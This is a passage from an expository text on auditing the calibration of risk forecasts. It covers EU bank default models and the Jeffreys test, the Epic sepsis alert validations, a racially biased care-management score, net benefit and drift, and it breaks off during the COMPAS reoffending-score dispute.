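Auditors should report the sample size, in total and per group, and whether the outcomes were independent. They should also report the bins or test they used, and choose these before seeing the outcomes, since picking among several bin counts afterward can lower the reported error. The error estimate should be accompanied by a confidence interval and, for ECE, the value that a perfectly calibrated system would show by chance.

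The report should also state the smallest error that the audit could have detected. For one group with $n$ cases and a rate near $p$, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about $2.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$:

| Cases in the group | Smallest detectable gap, rate near 50% | Smallest detectable gap, rate near 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 2.7 points |
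| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

The courier's report could then read:

> We grouped 1,000 parcels by their forecast probability of arriving on time, which was either 0.9 or 0.6. In the 0.9 group, 160 of 200 arrived on time (80%, 95% interval 74% to 86%). In the 0.6 group, 480 of 800 did (60%, interval 57% to 63%). The expected calibration error was 0.02, while a calibrated system issuing the same forecasts would average 0.014 by chance. We tested each group separately, splitting a 5% false-alarm rate between the two tests, and rejected calibration for the 0.9 forecasts but not for the 0.6 forecasts. The tests had an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the forecast and the true on-time rate of about 7 percentage points in the 0.9 group and 5 in the 0.6 group.

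## Bank default models: a target set by law and tested against defaults

A probability-of-default (PD) model estimates how likely a borrower is to default within the next year. Banks use the estimates when they approve and price loans. Large European banks also use them to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they must hold. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a PD that is too low. EU law therefore sets a calibration target for these models and requires banks to check their estimates against actual defaults every year.

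The link from PD to capital is a formula. For home loans, the minimum capital per euro lent is

$$K = \text{LGD}\times\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD})+\sqrt{0.15}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{0.85}}\right)-\text{PD}\right].$$

LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The first term in the brackets is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that it occurs once in a thousand years. The value 0.15 sets how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. Subtracting the PD leaves the losses beyond those of an average year. For a loan of €200,000 with an LGD of 25%, a PD of 1% requires about €5,000 of capital and a PD of 1.6% about €6,800.

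The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks and must approve each internal model before a bank may use it to calculate risk-weighted exposure amounts, the totals on which capital requirements are based. In June 2024, internal models produced about 60% of these banks' risk-weighted exposure amounts for credit risk, according to an ECB press release (2025). The rest came from standard weights set by regulators.

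### The target in the regulation

Article 180 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Requirements specific to PD estimation*, sets the core of the target by requiring banks to "estimate PDs by obligor grade from long run averages of one-year default rates". An obligor is a borrower, and a grade is a group of borrowers who are all assigned the same probability of default (PD). The ECB's *Guide to internal models* (2026) explains how the supervisor interprets such rules. It differs from the July 2025 edition only by omitting the material on another quantity, the conversion factor.

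Bankers use the word "calibration" for a step that forecasters would call recalibration. In the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted exposures*, calibrating the probability of default (PD) means making the estimates correspond to a target, the long-run average default rate.

A bank's one-year default rate is the share of borrowers not in default at the start of the year who default during it. The ECB expects banks to keep borrowers in the count even if their loans end early, and to follow those who move to another model. Otherwise, a bank could lower its measured default rate by moving weak borrowers elsewhere before they default. The count excludes rejected applicants because nobody can observe whether they would have defaulted.

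The long-run average needs a fair share of bad years. Suppose that in an invented economy 0.5% of a grade's borrowers default in a good year and 3% in a bad one, and that one year in five is bad. The long-run average is 1%. A bank with ten years of records, only one of them bad, would get 0.75% and underestimate the risk by a quarter. The ECB expects banks to guard against this in several steps:

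1. Use at least the five most recent years, and add earlier ones if they help to cover the likely range of default rates.
2. If defaults move with the economy, classify years as good or bad by a relevant economic indicator, and find the share of bad years over the last 20 years.
3. Check that the default history contains at least that share of bad years. If it contains fewer, adjust the average upward.
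4. Compare the result with the average for 2008 to 2018, a period that includes the financial crisis. A bank whose figure is lower must justify the difference or revise its figure.

A bank can match each grade's PD to that grade's long-run average default rate, or match the average PD of a larger group of borrowers to the group's long-run average and then check the grades within it. With the group method, the ECB looks for errors that run in the same direction across grades, even if none is statistically significant. This is a sensible addition to testing grades one by one, because separate tests may not detect that the PDs of seven grades are all slightly too low. If the seven errors were independent and each equally likely to be too high or too low, all seven would be too low in only one of 128 cases.

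Other requirements alongside the target rule out giving every borrower the same PD. Grades must differ in their default rates, and borrowers within a grade must carry similar risk. A grade fails if a sizeable subset of its borrowers defaults at a clearly different rate from the rest. The ECB also expects a model to work adequately within important subsets of the portfolio, such as regions, industries or borrowers with recent late payments. The courier's 0.6 forecast, which was right overall but wrong for both city and countryside, would have failed such a check.

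### The margin of conservatism

To calculate capital, a bank must add a margin of conservatism to the long-run average, which Article 179 of the regulation ties to the expected range of estimation errors. The ECB expects the margin to reflect how uncertain the average of the yearly default rates is, so it should be larger for grades with few borrowers and for short histories. Banks also add a margin for missing or inaccurate data.

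Suppose a grade in the invented economy has 1,000 borrowers and ten years of data. If the true default rate were 1% every year, chance would give the ten-year average a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. But good and bad years differ so much that the standard error is about 0.33 points, even if the years are independent. Adding years of data would reduce this error much more than adding borrowers. A bank that added one standard error as its margin would use a PD of 1.33% instead of 1%. The regulation does not specify how many standard errors to add, so two banks with the same data can use different margins.

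### Who checks the estimates

The bank's own validation function, the staff who test its models, does the first check. Under the ECB's guide, they must have their own access to the data and do most of their analyses without input from the unit responsible for the models. They compare PDs with actual default rates every year and fully validate important models at least every three years. Internal auditors then review the rating systems annually, including the validators' work.

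Neither the regulation nor the guide gives a numerical tolerance like the courier's 0.03. The bank sets its own thresholds for the comparison, and it must investigate any breach and, if necessary, make a correction such as recalibrating the model. For the ECB, a statistical test that finds no significant difference between PDs and default rates is not enough on its own to show that there is no material difference.

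Since each bank chooses its own methods, the supervisor also needs results it can compare. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) therefore set out a common list of tests for credit risk models. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) explain that banks under direct ECB supervision must report validation results for all their approved models. One test on the list compares a model's current AUROC with its AUROC at development to detect a loss of discrimination, and the Jeffreys test checks calibration.

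### The Jeffreys test

The Jeffreys test compares the PD of a grade at the start of the year with the defaults that follow. Suppose the grade has $N$ borrowers, of whom $D$ default. Before seeing the data, the test represents the unknown default rate by a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, known as the Jeffreys prior. After the data, the distribution is

$$\text{Beta}\left(D+\tfrac12,\; N-D+\tfrac12\right).$$

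The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, that the true default rate is at or below the stated PD. A small p-value means the true rate is probably higher.

If a grade has 1,000 borrowers and an estimated PD of 1%, and 16 borrowers default, the Jeffreys posterior distribution for the true default rate is Beta(16.5, 984.5). The probability that the rate is below 0.01 is 0.036, so the grade fails the test at the usual 5% level. A standard binomial calculation gives a similar result. If the PD were right, the probability of 16 or more defaults would be 0.048, and of 17 or more, 0.026. The Jeffreys value is roughly midway between the two.

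| Defaults among 1,000 borrowers | Observed default rate | p-value for a PD of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48 |
| 13 | 1.3% | 0.17 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.036 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.002 |

One year of data from one grade reveals only large errors. If the true default rate were 1.5%, the grade would have 16 or more defaults, and so fail the test, in about 43% of years. A bank that understated the risk by a third would therefore usually pass. If the true rate were 2%, the bank would fail about 85% of the time.

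Banks run the test on every grade and once on the whole portfolio. They report p-values instead of a pass or fail result, so the supervisor can allow for the number of tests. The ECB states that it will also consider the tests' limitations, especially for small samples.

The test is one-sided, so a PD that is far too high never fails. If none of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, the p-value would be almost 1. This suits a supervisor concerned mainly that banks might hold too little capital. A bank that overstates its PDs must hold more capital than it needs, so it has its own reason to correct the error.

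The test also uses the final PD, which includes the margin of conservatism. If the bank in the example had used 1.33% instead of 1%, the same 16 defaults would have given a p-value of about 0.22. A pass therefore shows that the data do not contradict the PD with the margin, but the PD without it may still be too low. Checking this requires comparing the PDs before the margin with the default rates, which the ECB also expects banks to do.

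### What a recession does to the test

The Jeffreys test treats defaults as independent, but in a recession the same rise in unemployment or interest rates hits many borrowers at once. In the invented economy, the bank sets the PD at 1%, exactly the long-run average that the law requires. But in a bad year about 30 of the 1,000 borrowers default, and the p-value is below one in a million. The grade fails the test in almost every bad year and almost never in a good one. Its overall failure rate is about 20%, four times the intended 5%.

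The error also favours the bank. If the bank had set the PD at 0.7%, well below the long-run average, the PD would still pass the test in nearly every good year, when only about five borrowers default. Several good years in a row would then look like strong evidence that the PD was right, even though it was too low.

A larger portfolio makes the problem worse. With 100,000 borrowers and a PD of 1%, chance alone hardly moves the default rate, so even a mild downturn that raises it to 1.1% gives a p-value of about 0.001. A low p-value in a recession is therefore weak evidence on its own that the PD misses the legal target. Comparing the PDs with default rates over the whole history, which the ECB also expects, is more informative.

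### Stable capital against a forecast for this year

The law makes banks give up some accuracy in predicting the coming year's defaults. In the invented economy, the PD stays at 1%, while the actual default rate is 0.5% in good years and 3% in bad ones. A model that could predict the state of the economy would give the correct rate each year. Its Brier score would be 0.0098, compared with 0.0099 for the constant 1%. The gain is so small because defaults are rare, which makes the Brier score a poor measure of what this kind of accuracy is worth.

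The effect on capital is much larger. Under the formula for home loans, the capital requirement for the €200,000 loan would be about €3,100 in a good year and €10,000 in a bad one, whereas with the long-run average it stays at €5,000. If the requirement rose and fell with each year's defaults, banks would need about three times as much capital just as losses were reducing what they had, and many would respond by lending less.

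The capital requirement still changes because borrowers can change grade. If a bank downgrades borrowers quickly when the economy weakens, its average PD rises even though the PD of each grade is fixed. If it changes grades slowly, its capital requirement is steadier, but the default rate within each grade varies more from year to year. The ECB takes a middle position. It says grades should reflect risk over a longer horizon than the one year covered by the PD, and considers two to three years appropriate for most portfolios. A borrower whose own situation worsens should still move to a worse grade. An auditor has to know how a bank assigns grades before interpreting a gap between PDs and one year's defaults, because a gap that is normal when grades change slowly can be a warning sign when they change quickly.

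### Prudent estimates against unbiased ones

The margin of conservatism makes the final PD deliberately miscalibrated. If the estimates without the margin are right, fewer borrowers default in the long run than the final PDs imply. This is reasonable for setting capital, because having too little in a crisis does more harm than holding somewhat too much. But it is a drawback for pricing, because a bank that charges borrowers for a 1.33% risk when the risk is 1% will lose good customers to competitors.

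The rules keep the estimate separate from the safety margin. The bank first estimates the probability of default (PD) without the margin. This estimate should match the long-run average default rate, and the bank then adds the margin for the capital calculation. For internal purposes such as lending decisions, the ECB allows banks to remove conservative add-ons or change the time horizon, as long as they justify and document the differences. Separating the two is better than building caution into the model, because nobody could then tell how much of a PD was forecast and how much was safety margin.

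### How close banks' estimates have come

There is evidence that banks have underestimated default risk, which the rules try to prevent. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) studied loans by German banks, which switched to internal models at different times. The probabilities of default (PDs) that banks reported for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. In a grade with a true default rate of 2%, a gap of that size would mean a reported PD of 1% to 1.5%.

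The reform that let German banks use these models dates from 2007, so the financial crisis could explain part of the gap, because default rates in a crisis exceed even a correct long-run average. But the crisis does not explain why the banks also charged higher interest rates on loans under the model-based approach. Those higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than the reported PDs implied. The study predates most of the current rules, including the ECB's guide, so its figures do not show how well banks' PDs match default rates today.

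The guide grew out of a large review of banks' internal models. The ECB, as supervisor, carried out the review to correct inconsistencies and reduce unjustified differences in the models' results.

### Machine-learning models

The July 2025 edition of the ECB's guide to internal models added a section on machine learning. The ECB uses the term for complex models that have many parameters and are hard to explain. It excludes linear and logistic regression, so many traditional credit scores fall outside the section. Machine-learning models have the same calibration target as other models. The additional expectations mostly concern problems that could make a model look better calibrated than it is.

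One such problem arises when a bank uses the same data twice, first to train a model that ranks borrowers and then to calculate the default rate of each grade. If 1,000 borrowers all have a 1% risk of default and ten of them default, a model flexible enough to memorize the data would put those ten in the worst grade and everyone else in the best. The bank would then calculate a PD of 100% for the worst grade and 0% for the best, although new borrowers in either grade would default at a rate of 1%. Real cases are less extreme, but the ECB warns that PDs can similarly be too low for apparently safe borrowers and too high for apparently risky ones. The average PD can still be right, so a test on the whole portfolio may miss the error. Banks have to assess this bias and pay particular attention to how the model performs on borrowers and periods outside its training data.

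Models that update themselves pose a different problem, because last year's defaults may be of little use in testing a model that has changed since. The ECB expects banks to justify using such models, monitor how each update affects the results, prevent important changes from taking effect automatically, and watch for small updates that add up to an important change. Banks may also have to validate these models more often than simpler ones.

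Banks must also be able to explain which factors drive a complex model's estimates, and show that it performs well enough to justify its complexity. Requiring an explanation could reduce accuracy if the best-performing model is too hard to explain, but it can also help people find errors before enough borrowers have defaulted for a statistical test to detect them.

The EU's AI Act will add a more general requirement for credit scoring. It classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 15 requires such systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics they used, but the article does not mention calibration. A provider could report AUROC alone, which measures only how well a system ranks borrowers by risk. The ECB notes that the Act could also affect capital models, because banks have to use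 the same ratings in their lending decisions. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

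## Hospital risk scores: the Epic sepsis alert and a care-management score

EU law specifies which event banks must predict and how to count it. No comparable rule covers the risk scores that US hospitals buy, so the developer usually chooses the outcome, and a hospital may not learn whether a score fits its patients until after installing it. One widely used score warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Another, which selects patients for extra help with chronic illness, predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score.

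### How the sepsis alert works

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses a cut-off, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches it. A lower cut-off catches more cases but causes more false alarms. For version 1, Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8.

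Epic's fact sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, so calibration needed a separate check.

### The 2021 validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. With a cut-off of 6, the results were:

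| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert caught a third of the sepsis cases, and about one in eight alerts was correct. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63. MedCity News (2021) reported this as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time, but AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often it classifies them correctly. The model classified 80% of stays correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

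Wong and colleagues also judged the calibration poor. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis, and the two sides had tested the same scores against different definitions of it. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, a definition the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The team did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

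### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital tunes it on data from its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic also changed the outcome the model predicts to Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

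The largest test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who followed 227,091 hospital visits after version 2 went live. At each site they set the cut-off at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Cut-off | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Scores above the cut-off followed by sepsis during the stay |
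|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 24% |

Version 2 ranks patients better than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites and was correct in 7% to 14% of its alerts. Among the patients with sepsis that version 2 flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis.

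The calibration plots are in the study's supplement, but the table allows a rough check. If the score were the percentage chance of sepsis during the stay, more than 37% of the scores above 37 at Emory should have been followed by sepsis. Only 14% were, and at the other three sites the share was also below the cut-off. Staff should therefore not read a score of 40 as a 40% chance. Wong and colleagues describe the scores only as reflecting risk, so Epic may not have meant them as percentages, but a scale from 0 to 100 is easy to read that way.

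The answer also depends on the time window. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the cut-off were followed by sepsis within four hours. It depends, too, on whether patients or scores are counted, since the model may score one patient hundreds of times. At Emory, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 when each visit counted once and 0.76 when each score during the stay counted separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many published validations count patients, for example by using each patient's highest score.

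Even the choice of patients affected the result. On Epic's advice, the four-site study excluded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Those patients still need care, so hospitals need to know that the published figures exclude them.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Doctors agree that a sepsis alert should predict sepsis, even if they define it differently. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a care-management score for which the problem was the choice of outcome to predict. Hospitals and insurers used the score to find patients for programs that offer extra nursing time and appointments to people with complex illnesses. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming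 year, as a stand-in for how much help the patient needed.

They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. For a given score, the two groups had similar costs in the following year. If $r$ is the score and $C$ the cost, then

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid r, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid r, \text{White}].$$

An audit against costs would therefore have found little wrong, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The program automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

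Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A model that predicts spending accurately reproduces this difference. The developer left race out of the inputs, but this did not help because the difference was in the spending the model was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that selecting patients by illness instead of predicted spending would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

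They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each:

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
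| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but the group accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the program to save money. The developer of the original score repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer on a score that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

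The original score was already close to calibrated for the outcome its developer had chosen, so more data or a better recalibration method would not have fixed it. Setting a calibration target requires first checking that the outcome is what the decision is meant to address. Equal calibration across groups also conflicts with equal error rates, even when everyone accepts the outcome.

### Four levels of calibration

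Once the outcome is settled, medical statisticians distinguish how strictly the probabilities have to match it. Van Calster and colleagues set out four levels in 2016:

| Level | Requirement | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the share of patients with the outcome | High risks too high and low risks too low |
| Weak | Predictions are also neither too extreme nor too moderate overall | Errors that cancel along the range, such as middle risks too high |
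| Moderate | Of the patients with predicted risk $p$, a share $p$ have the outcome | Errors for different kinds of patient with the same $p$ |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics | None |

The usual check for weak calibration fits the equation

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the outcomes. Weak calibration requires an intercept $\alpha$ of 0 and a slope $\beta$ of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have a true risk of 67%, and those at 20% have a true risk of 33%. The two constants do the same job as those in Platt scaling, so the check also supplies the correction.

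So far, "calibrated" has meant moderate calibration. Strong calibration is unattainable in practice because most combinations of age, diagnoses and test results occur only once. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for moderate calibration. To check it with a smooth curve, they suggest using at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, it takes about 11,000 visits to reach 200 sepsis cases.

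Published models often have even less evidence behind them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models for intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies tested their model on outside data. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* treats a p-value above 0.05 on a calibration test as a sign of good agreement, but one of its validation groups had only 73 patients, so few that a badly calibrated model could easily pass. A better example is *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, which applied a finished model to a second database without adjusting it and measured mean calibration and calibration slope.

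### Net benefit

A doctor also needs to know whether acting on a score does more good than harm. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, puts true and false alarms on one scale. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition and $C$ the harm of treating one who does not. At some risk $t$, treating and not treating are equally good. There $tB = (1-t)C$, so a false alarm costs $t/(1-t)$ times as much as a true alarm gains. With $TP$ true alarms and $FP$ false ones among $n$ patients,

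$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Suppose a hospital is willing to act at a risk of 10%. It then accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one. Among 1,000 patients the score raises 200 alerts, of which 40 are true. The net benefit is

$$\frac{40}{1000} - \frac{160}{1000}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.022.$$

The score's net benefit is equivalent to finding 22 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Never alerting has a net benefit of zero, and if 60 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, alerting for everyone has a net benefit of −0.044, so using the score is better than either.

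Miscalibration lowers the net benefit by moving patients across the threshold. Suppose the score overstates some risks, so that 100 more patients with a true risk of 5% appear to be at 10%. They add five true alerts and 95 false ones, and the net benefit falls from 0.022 to 0.017, even though the ranking of the patients may not have changed.

The published figures for the Epic models give rough values at the same 10% threshold. Version 1 was worth about 4 per 1,000 stays at Michigan in 2021, though a hospital that tolerated only seven false alarms per true one would have been slightly better off without the alert. Version 2, at the cut-offs in the four-site study, was worth about 6 per 1,000 at Michigan, 26 at OHSU, 14 at Emory and 6 at MetroHealth. AUROC alone would have been a poor guide to where the alert was worth having. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and Michigan the lowest, yet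 the alert was worth about the same at both because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

### Calibration drifts

A model fitted to a hospital's old records does not update when the hospital's patients and practices change. An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that a model that works in one setting or period may not work in another, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

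In a separate 2021 study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the daily share of patients with an Epic sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% within weeks of the first Covid admissions. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. These counts show that the model was working on a population unlike the one it had been built for. They do not show how much the calibration worsened, since Covid patients really were sicker than the patients they replaced.

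Slower drift is harder to detect. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and the model predicts an average sepsis risk of 6%. By the formula for the smallest detectable gap, a monthly audit would reliably detect a change only if the true rate moved by about 2 percentage points, for example to 8%. Pooling a year of data lowers this to 0.6 points, but by then the drift may have affected decisions for months. A sensible schedule combines a monthly check for sudden changes with a yearly one for small errors.

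New tests, new drugs, updates to the record software and changes in how staff record things can also cause drift. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so if a hospital's doctors began prescribing antibiotics earlier, its scores would have risen even if no patient was sicker.

### When the alert changes the outcome

A sepsis alert is meant to prompt treatment that prevents the sepsis it predicts, so a correct alert can look like a false alarm. Banks usually don't have this problem when they compare a predicted probability of default (PD) with later defaults.

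Take the 200 alerts again, and suppose that 40 of the patients would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases. An auditor now finds sepsis in 20 of the 200 patients, or 10%, although the correct forecast before treatment was 20%. The net benefit appears to be

$$\frac{20}{1000} - \frac{180}{1000}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0,$$

as if the alert were worthless, when it has just spared 20 people from sepsis. If the hospital then recalibrates on these outcomes, it halves the predicted risks. Some of the patients will no longer trigger an alert, staff will treat fewer of them early, and sepsis will rise again.

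The definition of sepsis can cause an error in the opposite direction. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff had taken a culture of a body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can cause a patient with failing organs to be recorded as a sepsis case when they might otherwise never have met the definition.

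The cleanest audit uses a silent period, when the software computes scores but shows them to nobody, so outcomes reflect usual care. In the four-site study, version 2 was live and version 1 ran silently, so alerts may have affected the outcomes that Wong and colleagues used to measure both models. Sepsis rates stayed in line with historical rates after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the overall effect was small. But all four sites had previously used live alerts from version 1, so the historical rates are not a baseline without alerts.

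A silent period ends when the alert goes live, and drift begins soon after. The hospital could then withhold alerts from a random sample of patients, but that is hard to justify if staff believe the alert saves lives. It could also estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment, which requires good records of why doctors treated some patients and not others. Either way, whoever sets the target has to specify whether the score predicts risk under usual care or risk after staff have responded to the alert.

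### Local recalibration and what it does to comparisons

Hospitals can adapt a purchased score in several ways. The simplest is to move the cut-off, which changes the number of alerts and leaves the scores as they were. A hospital can also adjust every probability to its own base rate. Suppose a model is calibrated at OHSU, where 7.1% of all visits involved sepsis, and MetroHealth, where 2.2% did, wants to use it. If patients with sepsis look alike at both places, and so do patients without it, the correction multiplies the odds by

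$$\frac{0.022/0.978}{0.071/0.929} \approx 0.29.$$

A forecast of 20% then becomes about 7%. If the forecasts are also too extreme or too moderate, the hospital can refit the slope. Version 2 updates the model itself on the hospital's past patients.

Hospitals have good reason to adapt Epic's prediction tools to their own patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the tools, including those for readmission and deterioration, performed worse in outside studies than in Epic's own, and that their performance varied widely between hospitals. It recommends local validation and locally chosen thresholds. A small hospital may struggle to follow this advice. One with 3,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 2% sees about 60 sepsis cases a year, which is enough to correct the average predicted risk but too few to retrain a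 complex model reliably.

The drawback is that version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model is no longer the same model at every hospital. Emory and MetroHealth had similar cut-offs, 37 and 35, but sepsis followed 14% of scores above the cut-off at one hospital and 24% at the other. A nurse who moves between the two can't assume that a high score means the same thing at both. A study at one hospital is also less useful to another than it used to be, because their models have different parameters.

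In principle, recalibration could make scores more comparable between hospitals. If every hospital adjusted its scores to be calibrated probabilities of the same outcome over the same period, a score of 20% would mean the same risk everywhere. The cut-offs that catch 60% of cases would still differ, because some hospitals have more patients whose sepsis is easy to foresee. Local tuning without a shared target works against comparability, because each hospital can end up with its own scale.

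### What US rules require developers to disclose

Federal certification rules have given hospitals some help in finding out how a vendor tested a score. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programs. Since January 2025, developers whose certified software includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. This requirement covers sepsis alerts.

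The rule, set out in ONC's guide *Decision support interventions* (2024), requires developers to disclose a tool's "validity" in test data from the same source as the training data, in outside data, and in local data from the hospital. They also have to describe how, and how often, they monitor validity. But the rule does not name a measure of validity, so a developer could report an AUROC and leave out calibration. Developers can also mark the results from outside and local data as unavailable, although the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's shows that hospitals need those results most.

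ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, will remove these disclosure requirements and a separate duty to manage the tools' risks when it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

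ONC's reason has some merit, since a disclosure that few clinicians read does little to improve care. But a hospital's data team could use the same information to evaluate a tool before the hospital buys it, and a small hospital without such a team has few other ways to get it. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that contracts will take over much of what certification used to secure. The federal rule never required calibration results from other hospitals that specify the outcome, patients and time window, but a hospital could ask for them when negotiating a contract.

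## Reoffending risk scores: calibration against equal error rates

US courts and prisons use risk scores to estimate who will commit another crime. Judges consult them when deciding whom to release before trial, and federal prisons use one to set how quickly prisoners can earn time credits toward early release. The best-known dispute about these scores was harder to settle than the problem with the care-management score, which went wrong because cost was a poor stand-in for illness. Here, both sides used the same outcome and the same defendants but disagreed about what fairness required.

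### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe. It gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide on release before trial. Its reporters searched public records for new arrests within two years, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates:

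| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, meaning rated medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again (false positive rate, FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those arrested again (false negative rate, FNR) | 28% | 48% |
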